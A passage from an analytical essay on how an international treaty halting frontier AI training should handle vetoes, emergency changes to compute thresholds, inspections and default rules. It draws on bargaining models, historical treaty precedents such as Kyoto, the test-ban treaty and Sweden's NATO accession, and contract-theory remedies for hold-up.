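| 31 | The old limits return unless both have approved the new ones | Can still refuse individual runs above 10²² FLOP | Can allow runs below 10²² FLOP without reporting them |

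During the first 30 days, delay hurts B more than A, which would normally give A the stronger bargaining position. But both governments know that delay will start to hurt A on day 31, so B has good reason to hold out until the deadline.

Suppose the world needs the new limits for 130 days, and each day is worth 1 to A and costs B 0.2. The first 30 days are automatic, so the two states bargain over the last 100, which are worth 100 to A and cost B 20. If they split the combined gain of 80 equally, A pays B 60 for its approval, three times what those 100 days cost B.

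If B could veto the change on day 0, the two states would have to bargain over all 130 days. A gains 130 from those days and B loses 26, so A would have to pay B 78 to split the net gain equally. The guaranteed 30 days therefore reduce A's payment by 18. They also let A verify the danger before deciding how much to offer.

A has another advantage because its inspectors must still approve runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP after those runs become legal again on day 31. Suppose that refusing those runs one at a time gives A 60% of the benefit of the new limits and imposes 60% of their cost on B. Only the remaining 40 of A's benefit and 8 of B's cost then depend on B's approval, and an equal split reduces A's payment from 60 to 24.

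B could retaliate by refusing harmless runs in A's laboratories, including runs for medical research, and the inspectors' power would become another bargaining tool. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring inspectors to give a technical reason for each refusal, although two hostile governments would probably disagree about which reasons were technical.

Inspectors also cannot make up for the loss of the lower Monitored Threshold. Once it returned to 10²² FLOP, nobody would have to report smaller runs. At the speed that Scher and colleagues use for their cluster limit, 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²¹ FLOP in under 18 hours. If the new method made such runs dangerous, many could finish during even a short lapse, and A could not undo them by approving the limits again a week later.

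### Gaps in the draft's decision rules

The calculation depends on whether a veto can take effect during the first 30 days, which the draft leaves unclear. One clause in Article III keeps emergency changes in effect for 30 days, while another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues comment that the body can decide quickly but that any member can veto its decisions. MIRI's summary says that emergency changes last "up to thirty days", which is also ambiguous. Adding a sentence that suspends the veto for those 30 days would resolve this.

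The draft also doesn't say whether the Director-General can make the same emergency change again on day 31. If so, a series of 30-day changes could become permanent without B's approval, unless B could veto each one. B couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, because that presumably requires consensus too. But if the Director-General can't repeat a change, B can wait for each one to expire.

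A Director-General who feared the deadline might use a pause order instead. Article IV allows an order to cover a whole class of training runs and to last until the technical body considers them safe. Unlike a threshold change, the order would not lapse after 30 days if the council did nothing. Either member could presumably still veto it. A pause order would also be a poor substitute for a lower Monitored Threshold, because it would depend on evidence from monitoring and the technical body would not know about small, unreported runs.

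Either government could weaken the emergency power in advance by blocking the appointment of a new Director-General, because the draft provides no acting head if the two cannot agree on a successor. The draft could let the incumbent stay until they agree, but the government that preferred the incumbent would then have less reason to compromise.

The most serious gap concerns challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Article X requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call, but the council can make that call only by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of a site in Nevada, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Either could also block an inspection of a friendly country. The same rule would seem to let a council member veto a finding that it had violated the treaty.

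Scher and colleagues based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but used the opposite approval rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. With two members, the closest equivalent would be to let either one start an inspection. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrain a government that wanted to use them to harass the other.

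The draft also seeks to catch violators by requiring continuous monitoring at declared data centres, protecting whistleblowers, and relying heavily on American and Chinese intelligence agencies. The ability to block an inspection therefore matters most for secret sites, which are hard to monitor from outside. If China refused an inspection of such a site, the United States would have to either tolerate the uncertainty or act outside the inspection system.

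### The case for two vetoes

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to dominate any agreement because both lead in AI. They want each government to be confident that the other is complying while giving up as little autonomy as possible, so their draft centralises only the functions they think need a common body. A government with large intelligence agencies might accept this more readily than a treaty that required it to rely on an independent inspectorate.

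They also argue that consensus makes the treaty resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits. If an American president wanted to raise the threshold to help the economy, China could refuse, and vice versa. This is a benefit in a halt that might last for decades. A state that wanted to resume training legally would have to persuade its main rival or leave the treaty.

But a veto makes it equally hard to tighten the limits, and a fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. The draft tries to slow this by banning research on more efficient training. If that ban worked well, a fixed threshold would lose its value slowly and the vetoes would do less harm. But the emergency power exists partly in case the ban doesn't work, so it is awkward that one government can let every emergency change expire.

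Scher and colleagues also worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions with little or no benefit, so they want careful review. The 30-day limit protects against such mistakes. A good compromise might be to keep it for the boundaries of restricted research, which could affect thousands of scientists, but allow a longer emergency period for FLOP thresholds.

### An earlier draft with majority voting

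*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies much more on voting. Its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties help elect for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. The head of the technical secretariat has the same 30-day emergency power, but for the later decision, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

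In the example above, B alone could no longer make the stricter thresholds lapse. A would need eight votes if all 15 members voted, or six if only the minimum of ten attended and voted. Challenge inspections also require only a majority, so a country would need allies to block an inspection of itself. The council could even adopt a threshold that both the United States and China opposed, which makes it hard to imagine either signing.

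The earlier draft is stricter about amendments. At least a third of the parties must support considering one, and every party must then accept it. An amendment recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A small country with no data centres could therefore block a change to the treaty's main text but not a change to the threshold. This veto protects small countries from larger ones rewriting their obligations, but it also lets each small country demand something in return for its consent.

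The two drafts also differ on what happens when regulators don't answer a laboratory's request to train a model of intermediate size. In *Article IV* of the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a request counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline by giving notice. In the later draft, training cannot begin without written approval from both inspectors. The earlier rule protects laboratories from a slow agency, but it also lets training go ahead when an overworked agency hasn't read the request, which the later rule prevents.

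### Safety institutes that can order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues would give the main technical decisions to AI Safety Institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise a training threshold and evaluate models above it during development. A developer would have to convince the institutes that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they decided it did, the treaty's parties would have to ensure that development stopped.

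This is narrower than a general halt because it stops only the models that fail. It also puts the decision close to the people with the best information. No government would have to propose a pause during a diplomatic crisis, and no council would have to vote, so in principle a state would have much less opportunity to demand concessions.

But Scholefield and colleagues leave final responsibility for enforcement with states. An institute might have formal authority to order a pause while the laboratory's government decided in practice whether it happened. The way testing is divided among institutes could increase that government's influence. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Marta Ziosi and others suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. Other institutes would then have to trust the results.

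The proposal also doesn't explain what happens if the institutes disagree. In 2025, China had no single official institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. If an American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese organisations did not, someone else would have to decide.

The institutes' information has limits too. Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A laboratory whose model failed a test could argue that the test was wrong, and its government might agree. A pause order would be more persuasive if several institutes had run the same test on the same model, but laboratories and security agencies might resist giving foreign testers the necessary access.

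### Leaving the end of the halt to a later agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a way to decide when a halt should end. The proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training computation. The restrictions start immediately, and the parties establish a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties have five years to agree on the conditions. If they cannot, they may agree to extend the treaty for two years or terminate it.

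Finke leaves the conditions open partly because a few years under the restrictions would show their effect on safety research and might make the conditions more accurate. Imposing the restrictions first matters because AI develops quickly. The proposal reverses the order of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research and left binding cuts for later.

The new organisation would have much of the real authority because it would have studied the problem for five years and would write the first proposal. Finke keeps formal authority with the parties to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. Governments might also refuse to sign if experts could overrule them. A government might, for example, be less cautious than the experts or disagree with them about how to weigh unemployment against more catastrophic risks.

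The drawback is the large number of vetoes. NATO has 32 members, so adding China would make 33 parties. In the earlier model, one worried state that had to share the gains equally with 32 indifferent ones would invest almost nothing, and the net gain would be about 6 out of a possible 100. Most NATO members would probably share some of the fear, so the real loss should be smaller. But one government with a promising laboratory could still block the conditions until it received an exemption.

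Finke suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, the agreement of a chosen subset of parties could be enough. With two equal vetoes instead of 33, the net gain in the model would be 75. The United States and China are the obvious candidates to hold those vetoes, but other governments would then have to accept that two countries could restart frontier training without their agreement.

If the parties have agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension by the five-year date, the treaty presumably ends. Finke warns that under any fixed time limit, developers who expect a treaty to expire can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development, and that the date can become a focus for lobbying. Both warnings apply to this proposal, and a government that wanted to resume training could encourage developers to prepare while refusing every set of conditions.

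Giving the final decision to the United States and China would have opposite effects in the two proposals. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a government that wants to relax the limits would need its rival's consent. Under Finke's proposal, a government would need that consent to keep the limits after five years.

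## What happened when earlier treaties deferred terms

Governments have often signed a treaty first and settled the hard parts later. In the cases below, some of them gained a lot from the delay. Sweden's admission to NATO is included for comparison, because its terms were settled from the start and the only open question was whether a member would veto it. None of these cases involved AI, so they apply to a halt treaty only by analogy.

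### Kyoto's forest rules

In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Negotiators fixed a target for each country but left open most of the rules for meeting it, including how much credit a country could claim for the carbon its forests absorb. Countries could use forest credits in place of real emission cuts, so nobody could tell how strict the targets were until those rules existed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UNFCCC COP 7* (2001) reports that 84 countries had signed by late 2001 but most were waiting for the rules before deciding whether to ratify. Of the industrial and former communist countries with targets, only Romania had ratified.

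The protocol could enter into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1%. When it rejected the protocol in March 2001, the other industrial countries accounted for 63.9%, so the protocol would fail to enter into force if countries with more than 8.9% of the group's emissions also stayed out.

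| Who refuses, after the US exit | Share of 1990 emissions | Share left for the 55% test |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% (fails) |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.4% (passes) |
| Canada | 3.3% | 60.6% (passes) |
| Japan and Canada | 11.8% | 52.1% (fails) |

Russia now had a veto that no drafter had given it. If the United States had joined, the treaty could have taken effect without Russia. Japan fell just short of a veto, but it could block the treaty together with either Canada or Australia. Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia all belonged to the Umbrella Group, a loose bargaining alliance.

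Canada, Japan and Russia obtained large allowances for carbon absorbed by forests when governments met in Bonn in July 2001. The governments began with a formula that counted 15% of the carbon absorbed by managed forests and capped the credit at 3% of a country's base-year emissions, then adjusted the results for "national circumstances". UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Buenos Aires Plan of Action* (2001), a decision under the UN climate convention, lists the allowances in millions of tonnes of carbon a year: 12 for Canada, 13 for Japan, 17.63 for Russia and 11.87 in total for the other 33 countries with a figure. Japan's allowance came to almost 4% of its 1990 emissions, which it had promised to cut by 6%.

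Russia wanted a higher limit and reopened the issue in Marrakesh that November. A draft decision dated 9 November, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), raised Russia's limit to 25 million tonnes. The version dated the next day raised it to 33 million. Both drafts describe the new figure as the correction of an error, but neither explains the error. An arithmetical mistake should not have two different corrections a day apart, so bargaining seems the more likely explanation. The final text, UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry*, still lists 17.63 million tonnes for Russia, with a footnote that changes it to 33 million.

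The Umbrella Group also used its position to weaken other rules. On 8 November it rejected a package that every other group had accepted, and ministers then negotiated through the following night. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Japan won a faster way for countries to regain lost emissions-trading rights. The European Union and the developing countries conceded much of this but got nearly all they wanted on compliance, including a rule that a country exceeding its target must make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period.

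The three largest allowances total 58 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 213 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is roughly 1.5% of the industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, a large amount for a treaty that aimed for a cut of about 5%. But these were upper limits, and the real damage was probably smaller. A pivotal state can insist on something that turns out to be worth little to it. Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third since the Soviet collapse, so it already had far more emission rights than it needed. Canada later chose not to count its managed forests at all, and in 2011 it announced it was leaving the protocol.

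The bigger problem was delay. Governments took four years to write the rules and another three to bring the treaty into force, in February 2005.

### Russia's second price

By 2004, Japan and Canada had ratified but Australia had refused, and the countries that had joined accounted for 44.2% of the emissions. Only two remaining countries had a large enough share for either one to bring the treaty into force by joining: Russia, with 17.4%, and the United States.

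Russia was also trying to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), for which it needed the European Union's agreement. In April a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, suggested an exchange in which Russia would ratify Kyoto and accept higher gas prices, and the EU would support its entry. On 21 May the EU signed an agreement backing Russia's bid. President Putin said the same day that the EU's concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Russia's attitude and that Russia would speed up ratification, as Space Daily reported, but he gave no firm date.

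The EU wanted Russia to raise its domestic gas prices to the level it charged abroad, but settled for much less. According to European Sources Online, Russia also got until 2007 to open its telephone market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory. Agence Europe's report on the summit, *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004), describes both the EU's disappointment on energy and Putin's promise on Kyoto.

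Putin denied that Kyoto ratification and WTO entry were a package, according to Frontline's *A new beginning*, but the analysts it cites were convinced that they were. The timing supports the analysts, since Russia ratified in November, less than six months after the summit. It does not show how far the EU softened its position on gas prices in return for Kyoto, because the EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO. Each side could withhold consent that the other needed, so this looks more like a trade between two veto holders than the one-sided hold-up in the two-state model. Russia did not receive its side of the trade until 2012, when it joined the WTO.

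The forest rules had been settled by 2004, so this second bargain came from the entry condition alone. The two bargains also did different kinds of damage. In 2001 Russia gained permission under the treaty to emit more, while in 2004 it gained trade terms and the treaty's limits stayed the same.

### The nuclear test ban and its 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, left few important terms open. The main one is "nuclear explosion", which the treaty bans but does not define. The leading nuclear powers have said they understand the ban to cover explosions of any size. The treaty also left the detailed procedures for on-site inspections to a preparatory commission.

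The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much stricter condition for entry into force than the Kyoto Protocol. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it. These states had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the final negotiations. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a formula that would make India's ratification necessary. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

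Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

Any of the nine could have demanded concessions in return for ratifying, but there is little sign of anything the others could offer that would persuade them. By holding out, they have stayed free of a binding ban. Some are also waiting for each other. Pakistan has said that it will not sign before India does, and many analysts think China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Even without bargaining, requiring so many ratifications is risky. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would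 ratify is only about 10%.

The treaty has still achieved a good deal. Its preparatory commission has been building a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories since the late 1990s, and about nine-tenths of them are working. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was a small explosion at a time when the network was far from complete. Russia said it would keep its stations running even after it withdrew its ratification.

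The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The American government has accused Russia of conducting very small tests that release nuclear energy, which Russia denies. Explosions that small are hard to detect from a distance, so inspections would matter most in this kind of dispute.

A standby halt treaty could have the same problem. States might build a chip register and share its data for years without inspectors ever gaining the right to enter a data centre, because that right depended on a ratification that never happened. A drafter who wants inspectors to have access early in a crisis should therefore not make that access depend on the same condition as the halt.

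### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

The most recent parallel is the Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO), which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. After missing a deadline in 2024, negotiators got the rest of the text adopted by postponing the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies made from them. The main text sets a target of making 20% of real-time production of these products available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations, but leaves the details of how this would work to the annex.

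Chronicle.lu's *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* (2026) explains that the Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect without its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Negotiators were due to finish the annex by the May 2026 Assembly. They extended their talks in March but failed to agree on 1 May, and on 20 May the Assembly gave them another year. They negotiated for two more weeks in November, after which WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the target as May 2027. The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said the session had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

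It is hard to blame one government for the delay, because the working group seeks consensus and the main division is between two large groups of countries. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that developing countries want legally binding contracts, signed when a user gets access to a pathogen. Wealthier countries with large drug industries have been wary of compulsory contracts that might slow research. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, maintains that the talks could have ended sooner if they had started from those countries' proposals. That may be true, but the talks could also have ended sooner if everyone had accepted the wealthier countries' text.

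The delay is partly deliberate. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations at the September session saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. Defining such a pathogen resembles the problem of defining a dangerous AI model.

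Nobody has won a final concession yet, so the harm so far is that the agreement is not in force. The harm would be much greater if a pandemic began before the agreement took effect. The country where the outbreak started would then control the samples everyone else needed, which would give it a decisive bargaining position that no country has today.

Indonesia did something like this around the start of 2007, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework for influenza that gives the organisation a share of pandemic vaccine production in return for access to viruses. Many people would call that outcome fair. A state that uses hold-up to get its way may have a good case.

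The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so a country with many of the largest vaccine makers has no vote on the annex. Like Kyoto's negotiators in 2001, those working on the annex have to choose between writing rules that suit the countries still in the talks and leaving room for the one that left. In the Bonn decision, Kyoto's negotiators left a little room for the United States by keeping its forest allowance blank and noting that it would be about 28 million tonnes.

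### Sweden and NATO, where only the vetoes were left

Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had almost nothing to negotiate about the terms of membership, because a new member accepts the same treaty as everyone else, but every existing member had to ratify its accession. All thirty members signed Sweden's accession protocol in July 2022, and all but Turkey and Hungary ratified it within three months.

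Turkey's main complaint was that Sweden tolerated supporters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Turkey, the EU and the United States all class as a terrorist organisation. Over the next 18 months Turkey obtained the following:

- Sweden resumed arms exports to Turkey, amended its constitution to allow tighter anti-terrorism laws, and made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation.
- Sweden promised to support Turkey's bid to join the EU, along with easier trade and visa rules.
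- NATO created a post of special coordinator for counter-terrorism.
- The US government approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters and upgrades three days after the Turkish parliament voted for Sweden in January 2024. President Erdoğan had openly connected the two.

Hungary ratified last, in February 2024, just after a visit from the Swedish prime minister and a deal to buy four more Swedish fighters.

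Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, almost 22 months after it applied. Until then it was outside the alliance's mutual defence guarantee, though Britain, the United States and others gave it security assurances. Finland applied on the same day, under the same treaty and subject to the same vetoes, but joined in April 2023, after less than eleven months. Turkey had fewer complaints about Finland. A state with a veto can ask for something in return for its consent, but how long it holds out depends on what it wants and whether the others can provide it.

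Sweden's case therefore shows that unanimity can give a state bargaining power even if the treaty has no important gaps. The test is imperfect, though, because a side agreement left a term open. In June 2022 Finland and Sweden signed a memorandum with Turkey, promising to deal with Turkish extradition requests promptly and thoroughly. The memorandum set no number of extraditions and no deadline, and Swedish courts decide such cases independently of the government. So Turkey could say a year later that Sweden had not kept its word, and nobody could prove it wrong. If a halt treaty relies on side agreements to win a reluctant state's consent, those agreements need to be worded as carefully as the treaty.

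### Statistical evidence from trade

Case studies can show that hold-up happens, but not how often it discourages investment. In *States Held Hostage*, the political scientist Allison Carnegie (2014) looks for its effects in trade. She argues that states avoid investments that would leave them dependent on a trading partner, because the partner could then demand political concessions, such as a change in foreign policy. If the WTO makes it harder to threaten a partner's trade, joining it should help most between states that differ politically, where the fear was greatest.

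She works this out in a formal model, and the results of her statistical tests fit its predictions. WTO membership raises trade most between states that differ in power, type of government or alliances. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the WTO only lowered tariffs. Membership also increases fixed capital investment, such as factories, and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts. These last two results matter most here because they concern the kind of spending that hold-up should discourage.

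During the 1990s, China's normal tariff rate in the United States came up for renewal every year, and losing it would have raised the average tariff from about 4% to about 31%. Congress regularly debated revoking the rate, often over human rights, but never did. The threat ended when China joined the WTO in 2001. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that removing the threat could explain more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Since Congress never revoked the rate, companies must have been reacting to the possibility of higher tariffs. A halt threshold that lapsed every 30 days unless a rival renewed it might discourage advance investment in a similar way.

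There are several reasons to be careful with this evidence. States choose when to join the WTO, and two states may both join and trade more because they were already becoming friendlier. Economists also disagree about how much the WTO increases trade, and Andrew Rose found little effect in a well-known 2004 paper. Above all, trade is a long series of small exchanges in which each side can punish the other, whereas a halt might depend on one decision.

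Carnegie (2015), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, adds that international institutions both reduce coercion and push it into other policy areas. A state that can no longer threaten tariffs may threaten aid or arms sales instead. If a halt treaty works the same way, fixing the threshold at signature would stop a pivotal state from bargaining over it, but that state could still refuse to activate the treaty until it got what it wanted on another issue.

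### How much weight the record can bear

These cases are a poor sample because each became well known after something went wrong, and treaties whose parties quietly filled the gaps attract less attention. The Chemical Weapons Convention went better. Its drafters left many inspection procedures to a preparatory commission, which had not settled all of them when the treaty entered into force in 1997, four years after it opened for signature.

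The Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it. The 65th ratification came in October 1996. The US Senate gave its approval with five days left, after the Clinton administration had warned that the country would otherwise miss its place on the new organisation's governing council. Delay put pressure on the United States because the other countries were going ahead without it.

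| Episode | Were important terms open? | Could one state block it? | What the reluctant states got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto forest credits, 2001 | Yes | Yes, Russia | Weaker limits inside the treaty |
| Kyoto ratification, 2004 | No | Yes, Russia | Trade terms outside the treaty |
| Test ban, since 1996 | Few | Yes, any of 44 | Freedom from a binding ban |
| Pandemic annex, since 2025 | Yes | In practice, under consensus | Not yet settled |
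| Sweden and NATO, 2022–2024 | Only in a side agreement | Yes, any member | Laws, arms sales and diplomatic support |
| Chemical weapons, 1993–1997 | Mostly technical ones | No | No payment needed for entry into force |

The pattern suggests that vetoes matter more than open terms. In every row where one state could block the treaty, there was a long delay, a concession or both, whether or not the terms were settled. Open terms seem to affect the kind of concession a state can get. Russia could get one by weakening the treaty when the forest rules were open, but when the terms were closed, Russia and Turkey had to ask for something else. That difference could matter for a halt, because a trade concession would leave the training threshold intact, while an exemption for a laboratory would weaken it. Six episodes are far too few to establish this, and the chemical weapons case differs from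 the others in many ways besides its entry rule. That case is also a limited guide to dealing with the United States and China, because a halt could not start without either of them.

Deferral may also have been the only way to get some of these agreements. If Kyoto's negotiators had insisted on settling the forest rules in 1997, they might well have left with nothing, since a conference devoted to those rules collapsed three years later in The Hague. In that case, a treaty with gaps should be compared with no treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin similarly concluded that a weak deal at Marrakesh was better than none. Deferring the pandemic annex is harder to defend this way, because the agreement cannot yet take effect and so protects nobody. Its supporters can reply that the adopted text narrowed the dispute to one subject, and that talks on it have continued.

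The model predicts that states will invest too little when they expect to be held up, and the record is mixed. The EU passed its emissions trading law in 2003, while Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol was still in doubt, and started trading in January 2005, before the protocol entered into force. Governments have spent roughly a billion dollars on the test ban's monitoring network without knowing whether the treaty would ever take effect. This does not refute the model, because they might have spent more if they had been sure. But both investments were useful without the full treaty, since the EU's system could cut European emissions on its own and the monitoring network also supplies data for tsunami warnings and earthquake research. States could likewise justify paying for a chip register that helped them enforce export controls or catch smugglers, even if they doubted that the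 halt would ever begin.

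## Rules for what applies if the parties do not agree

The value of a veto depends on what happens after a state uses it. If training continues while governments argue about the threshold, the states that fear a disaster have to offer something to stop it. If training has already stopped, the states that want to resume have to make the offer. Drafters choose between these situations when they write the default outcome, even for a term they don't know how to settle.

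### How much a default halt is worth

In the two-state model, B's refusal left A with nothing, so A expected to lose half the halt's value and invested only 25. Suppose the treaty instead stops training whether or not the states agree, under basic rules that give A 80% of the halt's value. B's consent adds the other 20%, perhaps because B's officials know where the unregistered chips are. The states split that 20% equally, so A keeps 90%. An extra unit of spending now raises A's share by 9/√*x*, which falls to 1 at *x* = 81, so A invests 81. The halt is worth 180, A pays B 18, and the net gain is 99 instead of 75.

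| Share of the value A gets without B's consent | Share A keeps after bargaining | A invests | A pays B | Net gain to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 50% | 75% | 56.25 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| 80% | 90% | 81 | 18 | 99 |
| All | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A weak default achieves most of the improvement. Compared with no default, one that secures half the value adds almost 19 to the net gain, and securing the other half adds only about 6 more. Drafters who can agree only on a crude rule should therefore still include it in the treaty.

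The default gives B 18 instead of 50, so B would need something in return for accepting it. A gains 56, which is enough to compensate B. If A paid B 44 at signature, each would be 12 better off than under the open term.

These figures assume that B obeys the default. If A thought there was only a 50% chance of that, the default would be worth 40% of the full value to A, and A would keep 70% of the full value after bargaining. It would then invest 49, and the net gain would be 91. Even an unreliable default helps in the model, as long as B keeps any bargain the two states reach. But a government that ignored the default might also ignore the bargain.

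A default halt also changes which side suffers from delay. B's laboratories would stand idle during the talks, so B could no longer improve its position by waiting.

### Remedies written for courts

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to protect investment by private parties when a contract has gaps. Each depends on something that is harder to arrange between governments.

In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term that at least one party dislikes. They called such a term a penalty default, because the threat of it gives that party a reason to raise the matter during negotiations. One of their examples is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, in which a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its crankshaft late. The court would not make the carrier pay for lost profits that the carrier had no reason to expect. A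 customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the carrier, which can then charge more or take more care. Scholars still disagree about which rules, if any, count as penalty defaults, as Boardman notes in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (2013).

A halt treaty could use a penalty default for military data centres. Inspectors might have the right to enter any site that its government had not listed as military at signature, so a government with secret sites would have to list them or risk an inspection. But a government that had left a site off the list would probably turn the inspectors away and argue about the wording afterwards, whereas a court can impose an unwelcome term on a company. Penalty defaults also work only when a party is withholding information. They would do little to settle the length of the halt, because no government yet knows how long it should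 last.

*A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) explores filling gaps in favour of the stronger party when they concern only the division of money. When a contract omits a price, no single price is efficient, because a higher one only moves money from one side to the other. The best guess at what the parties would have agreed must therefore reflect their relative bargaining strength. Under this approach, the United States and China might pay less towards inspections than under a formula based on national income, and so might sign more readily. But bargaining strength changes between signature and crisis. A default based on the parties' strength during the crisis would give a pivotal state the gains from hold-up without its having to demand them, so the shares should reflect their strength at signature.

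Option contracts look more promising. They fix the payments in advance and let one side decide later whether the transaction goes ahead. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, show that such a contract solves hold-up in a standard model if courts can verify whether the seller delivered. In their version, the seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on that decision.

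An option held by the buyer would suit the length of a halt, because the parties would not have to predict the right length when they sign. Suppose the buyer, A, can extend the halt by 90 days at a time by paying B a fixed 10. If another 90 days are worth 30 to A, it extends and keeps 20. Under an open term, B would take half of the 30. If better inspectors raise the value to 40, A keeps all of the extra 10, so it has the right incentive to train them. If an extension is worth only 4, A lets the halt end.

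Delivery here means that B's laboratories have stopped training. This is harder to verify than the arrival of a shipment, because inspectors can't be certain that nobody is training in secret. If they would catch B 70% of the time, and B would lose the payment of 10 when caught, B's expected loss from cheating is 7. That would not deter a government that valued a secret training run at more than 7.

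Renegotiation can also undermine an option. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* studies someone who invests in an asset that is worth more to the other party. The other party may hold up the investor, but the investment can also strengthen the investor's bargaining position by raising the asset's value to them. The paper finds that options give the efficient result when this improvement outweighs the hold-up. In a halt, spending on satellites and intelligence analysts would strengthen A's position in this way because they remain useful if B walks away, while training inspectors to work inside B's data centres would not.

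Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, tested option contracts in a laboratory with 490 participants. The investments directly benefited the other side, much as A's inspectors would protect B if B shared the danger. Standard theory implies that a contract is useless in this situation if the parties can always renegotiate it, but option contracts raised investment significantly compared with no contract. This is perhaps because an agreed price shapes what people feel entitled to demand, as in the Zurich experiments on rigid and flexible contracts. An agreed price for extending a halt might affect governments the same way, though the stakes would be far larger.

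Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, design the renegotiation itself. The contract gives one party all the bargaining power, so that party keeps every gain from its own investment. The other party receives only what it would get if the talks failed, so the drafters choose a default outcome that properly rewards that party's investment.

The contract shifts bargaining power by making delay expensive for one side. For example, that side could deposit money that it gets back later without interest. A large enough deposit could cancel a patient state's advantage in a crisis.

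The deposit would have to be enormous in a treaty between great powers. At an interest rate of 4%, a deposit of $10 billion costs its owner about $1.1 million a day. A government would barely notice that cost if it thought the halt would decide which country led in AI. A penalty of $100 million a day would require a deposit of more than $900 billion, which somebody would have to hold. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China would be reluctant to leave such a sum within their reach.

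Dewatripont and colleagues also rely on specific performance, where a court orders a party to do what it promised instead of paying damages. No court could make the American or Chinese government close a data centre. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* points out that enforcement is expensive even for private parties, and that courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did. Many businesses therefore write simple contracts and rely on reputation and repeated dealings. For a halt, this favours a default that a government can carry out with a short order to its own laboratories over one that requires calculating damages.

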